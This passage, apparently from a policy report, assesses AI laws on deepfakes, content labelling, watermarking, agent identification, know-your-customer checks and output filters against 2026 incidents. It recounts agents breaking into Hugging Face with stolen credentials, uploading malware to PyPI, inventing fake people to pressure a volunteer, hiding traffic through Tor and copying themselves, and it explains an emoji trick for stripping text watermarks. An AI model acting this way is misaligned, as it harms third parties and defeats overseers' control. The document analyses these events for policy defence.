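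The ban is less strict for users, prohibiting use only when a "deployer" sets out to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting for purely personal reasons, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is a matter for national criminal law.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites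 were still accessible in the EU as the ban came into force, although one day is too short to judge the ban.

Other governments are also targeting the tools. Britain has made it an offence to make or supply them, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the new offences. Minnesota also passed a ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick, a critic of Grok, agrees with the company that the law is far too broad. That objection is mostly about images. A duty to stop an AI agent from breaking into computers would restrict much less expression, so it would probably be easier to defend in a US court.

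### Could the EU's approach work as a safety rule?

Of all these measures, the EU's duty on providers comes closest to a safety rule for models. It applies before anyone is harmed, and regulators can enforce it without finding a malicious user. Unlike a penalty for users, it also gives companies a reason to change how they train a model, because refusal training and data cleaning count as safeguards.

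Suppose the EU kept the wording but replaced intimate images with unauthorised access to other people's computers. A company could not then sell an agent that foreseeably and reproducibly broke into outside systems unless it had adequate safeguards. This rule would be broader, but it would have at least three problems.

Under its preamble, the ban should not stop providers from developing a system's technical ability to make images, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release. If the rewritten rule kept these limits, it would not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model or the other tests of summer 2026.

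Forbidden images are also easier to recognise than unauthorised computer access. A filter can detect nudity in a picture, even if it cannot detect whether the person consented. A command that logs into a server looks the same whether or not the owner has given permission. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it wrongly assumed it had permission.

The word "reproducible" is also harder to apply to agents' unsanctioned actions than to Grok's images. Anyone could repeat a request to Grok and get a similar picture. In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and a court would have to decide whether that is often enough to count as reproducible. It should be for an agent that runs millions of times a day, but the drafters would do better to write a threshold into the law than to leave the decision to a judge.

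### If no one asked for the harm

The three questions about internal use, ill-intentioned people and resistance by the model give different answers for different parts of these laws.

| Rule | Does it need an ill-intentioned person? | Does it apply to internal use? | Does it work if the model acts against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crimes | It needs a person who knowingly publishes | No | No, it places no restraint on the model |
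| TAKE IT DOWN Act, takedown duty | No | No | Partly; the platform can delete images, but a model can post altered ones |
| DEFIANCE and NO FAKES Acts | They need someone to sue | Rarely | No, apart from takedowns under NO FAKES |
| EU ban, provider's duty | No | Mostly not | Only as well as the safeguards do |

The takedown duty does best on the first question. If an AI agent made a fake nude of someone to pressure them and posted it on X, the victim could have it removed within 48 hours without anyone having to establish whether a person had ordered it. This makes the duty slightly useful against a misaligned system, but an agent could produce altered versions faster than a victim could write notices.

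These laws apply only to certain images and recordings, so the answers in the table hardly matter for other kinds of harm. AISI's test came closest to the laws' subject because the agent deceived a real volunteer with false identities, but it had invented those people. The TAKE IT DOWN and DEFIANCE Acts require an intimate image of an identifiable individual, and the NO FAKES Act would protect the voice and likeness of real people, so inventing a colleague breaks none of them. If the agent had cloned a real developer's voice, that developer might have had a claim under the NO FAKES Act, but the deceived volunteer would not.

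In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took credentials and code. The break-in involved no deepfakes, so it would have happened even if AI providers had blocked forbidden images and platforms had immediately deleted any that got through. Those measures also wouldn't stop a model from copying itself onto another company's servers.

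## Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling laws cover far more material than deepfake laws but require less. People may still make and share the content, as long as it is marked as AI-generated. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, report that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on watermarks and records of origin to deal with AI disinformation, and that China had rules on AI-generated deepfakes as early as 2022.

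### Three ways to mark content

A visible notice is a caption, an icon or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. People can read or hear it without special software, but anyone can cut it out.

Signed metadata is information stored in a file next to the picture or sound. The AI company's software records that AI made the file, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that wrote it. The signature is very hard to forge without the key but easy to remove, since a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata.

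A statistical watermark is part of the content itself, made of pixel changes too small to see in an image or a pattern of word choices in text. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple version for text in 2023. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous word to sort the vocabulary at random into favoured and other words, then makes the favoured words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the favoured words.

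Suppose a text has *T* words, of which *g* are favoured, and that a share γ would be favoured by chance in a text without the watermark. The test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

The numerator is the number of favoured words beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For *T* = 200 and γ = 0.25, chance predicts 50 favoured words with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 90, *z* is 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion ordinary texts would score that high.

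This method is a poor fit for short posts. A 20-word message with nine favoured words has the same share, 45%, but its *z* is only about 2.1. Roughly 4% of ordinary messages of that length would score at least as high, so a platform that checked a million human-written messages this way would wrongly flag about 40,000.

Editing also weakens the signal. If a rewrite lowers the share of favoured words from 45% to 35%, *z* for 200 words falls to about 3.3, and the detector needs 800 words to get back to 6.5. In general, halving the excess of favoured words quadruples the amount of text the detector needs.

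### What the laws require

The European Union, California and China all now require some form of marking.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video, text and virtual scenes |
| Duty on AI companies | Hidden mark and a way to detect it | Hidden mark, optional visible label and a free detection tool | Hidden mark in metadata, plus a visible label where content could mislead |
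| Duty on platforms | None under the AI Act | Detect and show origin data | Check for marks and label content |
| Start | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026; platforms from January 2027 | September 1, 2025 |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the labelling duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also banned nudification apps, gave systems already on the market four more months, until December 2, to comply with the marking requirement. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

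Article 50 also requires those who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Act's exemption for personal use covers people who post their own deepfakes on social media. The AI company must still put a hidden mark in the file, but the guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve it.

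A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the code asks for at least two layers of marking where necessary, because its drafters accepted that no single technique meets all of the law's requirements. In practice, the two layers are signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Companies may also log what their systems generate and later compare suspicious files against the log. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, because a fact-checker currently has to try each company's detector in turn.

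The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the part of the code that covers marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, the company behind Grok, is not on the list. It must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* applies to companies whose publicly accessible AI systems have more than a million monthly users. The hidden mark must identify the system that made the content, record when it did so, and include a unique identifier, according to an analysis of a later bill, the California State Assembly's *AB 2713*. Under the amendments summarised in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, websites that host AI systems for download will be barred from distributing systems that fail to comply. Each violation of the Act can cost $5,000. Only state and local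 authorities can sue, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot.

From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to check what users post for origin data. A 2025 amendment added this duty, which covers platforms with more than two million monthly users (Mayer Brown, 2025). From January 2028, makers of cameras and phones will have to offer a mark for genuine recordings. Marking genuine recordings has an advantage over labelling fakes, because people who want to be believed have a reason to keep the mark.

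China requires the most of platforms, which must check a file's metadata and tell users whether the content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated, depending on the evidence. The rules also forbid anyone to remove, alter or forge a label. But an AI company can provide content without a visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the company keeps a record for at least six months.

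### Do labels reach people, and do they matter?

A mark on AI-generated content helps the public only if platforms preserve it and show it to viewers. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and it put the notice in the video's description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that several platforms had labelled about 30% of the 516 AI-generated images and videos it posted in a larger test. Both tests took place before the European and Californian duties applied, so they measure what companies did voluntarily. The results give good reason to regulate platforms as well as AI companies, which the EU has mostly not done.

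Watermarks survive copying better than metadata does, but a determined person can often remove them. In a 2023 experiment, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added random noise to watermarked images and had an AI model restore the images. This removed between 93% and 99% of RivaGAN watermarks, which had resisted simpler attacks almost completely. Text watermarks held up better in a study by Kirchenbauer's group. After people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, the detector still recognised the watermark at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, but it needed about 800 words or word parts, and few social media posts are that long.

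Newer watermarks may be stronger than the ones in these experiments. However, IPTC, the news industry's standards body, finds in *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) that no technical solution yet meets all four of the EU's criteria.

Even when people see a label, it has a modest effect on what they believe. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the size of that shift.

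This isn't obviously a failure. A sound argument is no worse because software wrote it, and the label was never meant to refute anything. Deepfakes are a harder test, since a fake video of an event is no evidence that the event took place. In three experiments with 673 participants in total, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The confession still influenced many participants' judgments of the person's guilt, even if they had read a warning beforehand and believed it.

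Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated a headline as less accurate when it had an AI label, whether it was true or false and whether AI or a human had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Readers apparently take the "AI-generated" label as a mild warning about accuracy, although it only describes how the headline was written.

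A label would not have warned voters that the voice in the Biden robocall was AI-generated. They heard it over the phone, so metadata would never have reached them, and Steve Kramer was not going to add a spoken notice to a call meant to deceive. Afterward, a watermark in the audio might have helped investigators identify the company whose software made the recording, if enough of the signal had survived the phone line.

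### When the AI system is the source of the problem

Labeling largely does not depend on anyone having bad intentions, because an AI company marks everything its image generator produces, whatever the user wants. It does depend on the company's cooperation. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners on transparency tools, which include its SynthID watermark. But someone who runs a freely downloadable model can turn the marking software off. As long as some generators leave no mark, the lack of a mark does not show that a person made the content.

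The labeling laws cover only part of a developer's internal use. California's Act applies to systems the public can use. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that China's general rules on generative AI have a similar limit because the government dropped a plan to cover research and other non-public uses. The EU's labeling duty can cover a system that a company builds and puts into service for its own staff, with an exception for some technical output that stays inside the company. The EU AI Act also exempts research and testing before release.

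A misaligned model would find a watermark harder to avoid than an instruction, because the company's software adds the watermark while choosing each word. But Kirchenbauer's team described a way around it, in which a model writes an emoji after every word and someone then deletes the emojis. The detector sorts the vocabulary according to the previous word, so after the deletion it uses the wrong word and no longer finds the watermark. An agent that can run code could delete the emojis itself. A model that copied itself to another company's servers could also run there without the watermarking software.

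A more important limit is which content must be marked. Article 50 covers content that people see, hear or read. The European Commission excludes source code, web requests, a model's written reasoning and messages sent only between agents. These exclusions cover most of what the agents did in the summer of 2026, including the messages between OpenAI's agents and the malicious software that Mythos 5 uploaded.

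Extending the labelling duty to code and commands would not help much. Watermarking needs some freedom in the choice of words, but a computer command often has only one correct form, so changing a word to add the watermark might stop the command from running. Even if a command were perfectly marked, it would still work. A database would delete its records when an authorised account sent a valid command, and the owner would learn only afterwards that the command came from an AI system.

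Labels could reduce loss-of-control risk in one case. If a misaligned system tried to mislead its overseers with a fake photograph or recording, a watermark could expose it. The agents in the 2026 incidents did not do this and relied on text, credentials and code. But researchers worry about persuasion, among other abilities, in more capable systems, and a watermark that the model does not control would be useful if such systems tried to deceive people with fake evidence.

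### Agents that have to identify themselves

Article 50 also covers conversations with AI, and this part is more relevant to loss of control than the part on files. A company that offers an AI system meant to interact with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. If the company cannot predict when its agent will meet a person, the agent should identify itself whenever such a meeting is reasonably likely. A hidden watermark or a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough.

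Since 2019, California has banned passing off a bot as human to sell something or influence a vote. The ban applies only if someone intends to mislead, and there may be no such person if an AI agent poses as a human without being told to. The EU's duty instead concerns the system's design, so a regulator does not have to prove that anyone intended the deception.

AISI's test, in which an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer, is close to the situation this rule addresses. If each message had carried a notice that an AI system wrote it, the volunteer would have had good reason to doubt that independent people supported the change. However, the AI Act may not have required such notices. It excludes testing before release unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions", and it is doubtful whether a security exercise that was supposed to stay on a simulated network meets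 that description.

A developer can meet much of the duty by training or instructing an agent to disclose what it is, but an agent willing to invent colleagues may well ignore that instruction. It would be safer to have separate software add the notice to every outgoing email, without relying on the agent. This works only for channels the developer controls, so an agent that opens an account on an outside website and posts through a browser would bypass it.

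Agent identifiers are another approach to this problem, and give outsiders something to check. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each running copy of an AI system have its own identifier, linked to information others could look up, such as who developed it and whether it had been involved in earlier incidents. A separate identifier for each copy would have been useful in July, when only some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack. The Commission's guidelines mention verifiable identifiers as one way for an agent to disclose that it is an AI, and suggest that the EU's planned digital identity wallets could store the credentials.

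One technical version of a label resembles signed metadata. The agent's operator uses a secret key to sign each request the agent sends to a website. The website's owner can check the signature against a public key to identify the company responsible, and contact it if the agent misbehaves. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. Tracing the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents took a week, which signed requests could have shortened.

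Signed requests would have identified OpenAI's agents only if the agents had kept signing them. The agents reached the internet by a route the company had not intended, and their traffic might have bypassed software that signed requests on the approved route. An identifier therefore restrains an uncooperative agent only if websites refuse access to visitors without one. That could be reasonable for sensitive actions, such as changing a widely used software package. Requiring identification for ordinary browsing would have serious drawbacks, because it would also shut out people without credentials and make it harder for people with them to remain anonymous.

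Companies may also prefer that their agents go unrecognised, because a shop that can recognise agents can block them. Perplexity's agents, for example, hid from Amazon. A legal duty to identify agents would remove the advantage of hiding them and leave websites with fewer legitimate unidentified agents to sort through. Stolen credentials would remain a problem. OpenAI's agents used valid ones at Hugging Face, and a system that checks only validity would have let them in.

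## Identity checks on customers

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to identify the buyer before a sale. Banks have worked under such rules for decades because criminals need accounts to move money. Lawmakers and companies now apply the same idea to three things that someone planning serious harm with AI might have to buy: computing power, access to a powerful model, and synthetic DNA.

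### The five steps

Suppose a new customer asks a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, for several hundred AI chips for a month. A full check would go like this:

1. **Identify.** The customer gives a name, an address and a means of payment. A business also names its owners.
2. **Verify.** The cloud company compares these details with something that is hard to make up, such as a passport, a company register or a bank account.
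3. **Screen.** It looks for the customer on lists of sanctioned people and known offenders, and considers whether the order makes sense for this buyer.
4. **Monitor.** It watches for activity that does not fit, such as a small accountancy firm that starts training a large model.
5. **Report.** It refuses or suspends a suspicious customer and alerts the authorities.

Screening a false name turns up nothing, so screening is only as good as the verification before it. Monitoring depends less on verification because it looks at account activity, and it can catch a customer whose documents passed verification.

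### Cloud computing

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. According to BIS, the department's export control agency, the duty would also have covered the companies' foreign resellers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes an additional proposed duty to tell the government about any deal with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A provider that deliberately avoided learning about such a deal would have been treated as knowing about it.

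The Department of Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor withdrawn its proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not enacted. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

The US government has since approached the problem through export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have made customer checks a condition for obtaining large numbers of advanced chips abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration later imposed many of the same know-your-customer requirements in individual deals.

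A new rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could legally rent them in another country, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

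To comply, data centres will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which is a large part of know-your-customer (KYC) checks. But ownership matters under the rule only because it shows where the customer is based. The purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule therefore doesn't cover an American criminal or an American developer with a dangerously misaligned model.

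### Access to powerful models

No general US law requires AI companies to check who uses their models, so most existing checks are the companies' own. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals who verify their identity easier access to its models' hacking-related abilities. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, and in April 2026 it offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws.

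These programmes exist because the same request can be innocent or dangerous depending on who makes it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but someone who wanted to build a virus that escapes the immune system could ask the same question as one of a series that looks harmless. A filter that checks only the text of the prompt has to refuse both people or help both, and a user can easily lie in the prompt about being a researcher.

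Wybitul proposes software that sorts each answer into a risk category. Users would receive answers in a category such as advanced virology only if an outside party had verified that they belong to, say, a recognised laboratory. Everyday questions would need no verification, and the system would still refuse plainly harmful ones. The proposal is theoretical and does not settle which forms of verification to accept or how to limit false alarms.

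For misuse this is a sensible trade-off, since it loosens the strictest limits for people with a good reason to ask. But it can increase the risk of loss of control. AISI, a government body that would have passed any identity check, was able to switch off the developers' cyber filters in July because it was a "trusted testing partner". Verification tested whether the customer was honest, but the trouble came from the model. A trusted-access programme that removes safeguards for honest customers therefore increases the number of places where a misaligned model can run without safeguards.

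A company could require more of its trusted customers than proof of identity. Anthropic has now set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If such requirements include a sealed network and live monitoring, the access check also covers whether the customer can contain the model, which would give some protection whether the danger came from the customer or the model.

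### Synthetic DNA

Biologists order DNA online from companies that make it to specification, or print it in their own laboratories with a benchtop synthesiser. An AI system that can describe a dangerous virus cannot make anyone sick without physical material, so the DNA seller is a useful place to intervene. Sellers can check the customer, and they can also check the order by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.

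In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders was largely voluntary until November 5, 2026, when the White House made it a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

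Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, relays other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a terrorist could order many short pieces from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many older ones in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

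The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would cover the whole market, directs the commerce secretary to write binding rules. Gene synthesis companies would have to screen both orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* says that they would also have to submit to audits and support a system for detecting orders split between sellers, with fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies.

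Mandatory screening for DNA synthesis has unusually wide support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter calling for it (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). But the Senate bill and a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, were still pending on November 12, and NTI hopes for a combined bill early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign sellers that want American customers would have to follow them.

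### A criminal, an agent and a developer

The same five steps have very different effects on a criminal who gives a false name, an AI agent that tries to open an account by itself, and a developer that runs its own model.

| Step | Criminal | AI agent | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Gives a false name | Invents a name or uses someone else's | No sale, so no check |
| Verify | Needs a forged or stolen document | Needs the same, and a way to pay | None |
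| Screen | Passes if the false name is clean | Passes if the invented name is clean | None |
| Monitor | Unusual activity may draw attention | Unusual activity may draw attention | None by an outside seller |
| Report | Risks arrest | Loses the account | None |

An identity check can deter a criminal because it might block the purchase or lead the police to the buyer. Military strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. An AI agent faces only denial, because arrest and fines mean little to it. A report could still help if it reached the agent's developer, who could shut the agent down.

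An agent can also use a real person's identity. If a verified virologist gave an agent access to her account, Wybitul's system would treat the agent's questions as hers. The system would have verified her identity correctly, but nobody would have examined the agent.

A developer never goes through a customer identity check to use its own model, because it does not have to buy it. If the developer rents computers from a cloud company, the cloud company will confirm that the customer is, for example, OpenAI, and provide them. No version of KYC would therefore have prevented the tests of summer 2026 from starting.

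Checks on model access are the least useful of the three against loss of control, because a model doesn't need to buy access to itself. Checks on computing power and DNA could help more, because an agent acting on its own might have to get these from somebody else. An agent trying to copy itself to rented servers would need an account and a means of payment, and a strict cloud company might refuse it, though the agent could break into somebody's servers instead. The 2024 proposal would have stopped such an agent only some of the time, because it concerned foreign customers and an agent could claim to be American.

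DNA screening remains the most effective of these checks when the threat is an AI, because it examines the ordered sequence as well as the customer's identity. A screener that recognises part of the smallpox genome will flag the order whether it came from a terrorist, an AI agent, or a well-meaning scientist whom an agent had persuaded to place it.

### How the agents got their accounts

The summer incidents tested some ordinary sign-up checks. Those checks were much weaker than a bank's, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about KYC.

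Mythos 5 set out to upload its malicious software to PyPI, the library from which most Python programs are installed. It needed an email address to open an account there. The first email service it tried required a phone number, and phone numbers cost money. According to Anthropic, the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but failed at both. It then found a free disposable-email service whose domain PyPI had not blocked, registered with one of its addresses, and published three versions of the package.

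One fairly crude check did stop the model, at least for a while. The obstacle seems to have been the price of the phone number more than having to prove its identity. This is a little encouraging, since a small charge is much easier to introduce than a passport check. But a charge would not stop an agent with a budget, and businesses increasingly want agents that can pay for things.

In AISI's tests, an agent invented people to pressure a volunteer, using fake accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent considered starting again under a new name. It also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. It left accounts with instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and followed.

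That last detail is a problem for any rule that focuses on sign-up. Even if a person with a passport had opened those accounts, the identity check would not have shown who was using them a day later. Only continued monitoring could catch that, and monitoring is how the episode ended. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour of discovering the malicious submission.

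A real identity check would probably have helped somewhat, because an agent that had to produce a different passport for each invented colleague would have found it much harder to pose as several people. But GitHub would have had to demand documents from millions of volunteers, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous, to stop something that a careful reviewer stopped anyway. An agent can also sometimes skip registration altogether, as OpenAI's agents did when they used stolen credentials at Hugging Face.

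### The laxest seller

The email services show a general weakness of KYC. If several sellers offer the same thing, a buyer refused by one can go to another, so the protection is only about as good as the least careful seller's checks.

DNA is a useful case because its reformers have set themselves a number. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Suppose that exactly 80% do, that they always catch a dangerous order, and that a buyer picks sellers at random. One attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

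1 − 0.8ⁿ

which comes to 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten. An 80% coverage rate sounds high, but it offers little protection against a buyer who can keep trying.

The result changes if a refusal has consequences. A terrorist who expects the first refusal to lead to an FBI investigation has only one attempt, with an 80% chance of getting caught. This is why Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it unclear which providers might let a bad order through. A buyer who knows which providers are lax can go straight to them and avoid the 80% that would refuse.

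This solution works less well on AI agents. An agent can try a hundred sellers in an afternoon, and when Mythos 5 failed at one email service, it looked for another. To stop such a buyer, sellers would have to share their refusals quickly or all apply the same minimum standard. The Senate bill's provisions on split orders go in that direction. When the purchase is only a step towards something else, the service at the next step can also run checks. PyPI, for example, can decide which email addresses to accept, and it has good reason to be strict about new publishers because its packages run on other people's computers.

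### Access checks instead of general oversight

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, published in May on the policy blog Truth on the Market, Kristian Stout (2026) argues that checks of this kind are a better basis for AI policy than supervision of AI systems as a whole. He thinks that in most of the scenarios that worry people, the risk comes from someone getting hold of a particular capability, such as advanced hacking, rather than from the mere existence of a model. He therefore wants policy to concentrate on access to the most sensitive capabilities, and suggests monitoring for unusual patterns of use and something like KYC for "certain high-end access points". He calls this worth considering but does not claim that it is obviously correct.

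Stout criticises a proposal for independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government to certify that AI systems meet safety goals. Supporters present this as a market-based alternative to regulation. Stout argues that it would be state regulation in another form, because the verifiers would need access to company secrets and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates. He adds that companies would be paying the people who judge them, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. He also fears that central oversight would slow the spread of AI tools for defence, which he considers the best protection.

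The objection about who pays the verifier is serious. Stout gained some new evidence over the summer, because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built, and AISI is also an outside tester. Each additional verifier is another organisation that might run a powerful model with its filters off and its network badly configured.

Stout's argument for access checks depends on a condition he states himself, that the concern is "misuse of specific capabilities". The incidents, which all became public after he wrote, do not meet that condition. The agents were already inside the organisations that ran them, so there was no access point between the model and its operator at which a seller could have asked questions. Even if everything Stout says about misuse is right, some other rule may be needed for what developers and testers do with their own models. His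 case is strongest as an argument about where to direct additional effort against criminals.

### Defences that work against any attacker

A different way to avoid relying on oversight of developers is to make the rest of society harder to damage. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy works on the first two stages. They want more work on the last three, which they call adaptation:

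- Avoidance makes a harmful act harder or more costly to attempt, for example by limiting "the user's or the AI system's access to key resources".
- Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds. A company can warn its staff about suspicious emails, or let very few people see its most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as backup power does for a hospital during an attack on the grid.

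One argument is that controlling who develops and obtains AI will get harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. A policy that tried to restrict access to a fixed level of capability would have to supervise more and more people, eventually including private individuals.

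Much adaptation plainly works whatever the source of an attack, though Bernardi and colleagues do not say so outright. They note that in some cases of loss of control there may be no user. A backup generator keeps a hospital running whoever attacked the grid. In AISI's tests, a member of the public who suspected the malicious code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment, which works just as well against human attackers.

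The three kinds of customer check differ in how well they protect against loss of control. Checks on model access limit the spread of a capability, which is irrelevant once the model itself is the threat. Checks on DNA and computing power limit resources that an attacker needs, and an AI system may need them as much as a person does.

Incidents from the same summer also show the limits of adaptation. Other people's systems installed the package that Mythos 5 uploaded, and Hugging Face did not keep OpenAI's agents out. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Defenders also need time to prepare, and Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, which would be worst where the damage is irreversible. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on development and access.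 In their example of loss of control, institutions gradually hand over more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. The defences they suggest, such as human approval for high-stakes decisions, audits and protection for whistleblowers, work only if institutions still have the power to refuse.

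## Filters on what a model may output

A filter checks what someone asks a model to do and what the model then does, so it can run without identifying the customer. Of the five remedies, filters have the best evidence that they would have worked against the agents of summer 2026 if the testers had left the filters on.

### How the layers fit together

Developers usually start with refusal training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further on examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for answers that human or AI graders consider appropriate. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the GPT-4 era, reports that OpenAI cut GPT-4's rule-breaking responses by 82%, but that people found ways around its restrictions within 24 hours of its release. Refusals are also part of the model itself, so if training has produced a misaligned model, there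 is no guarantee that it will refuse what it should.

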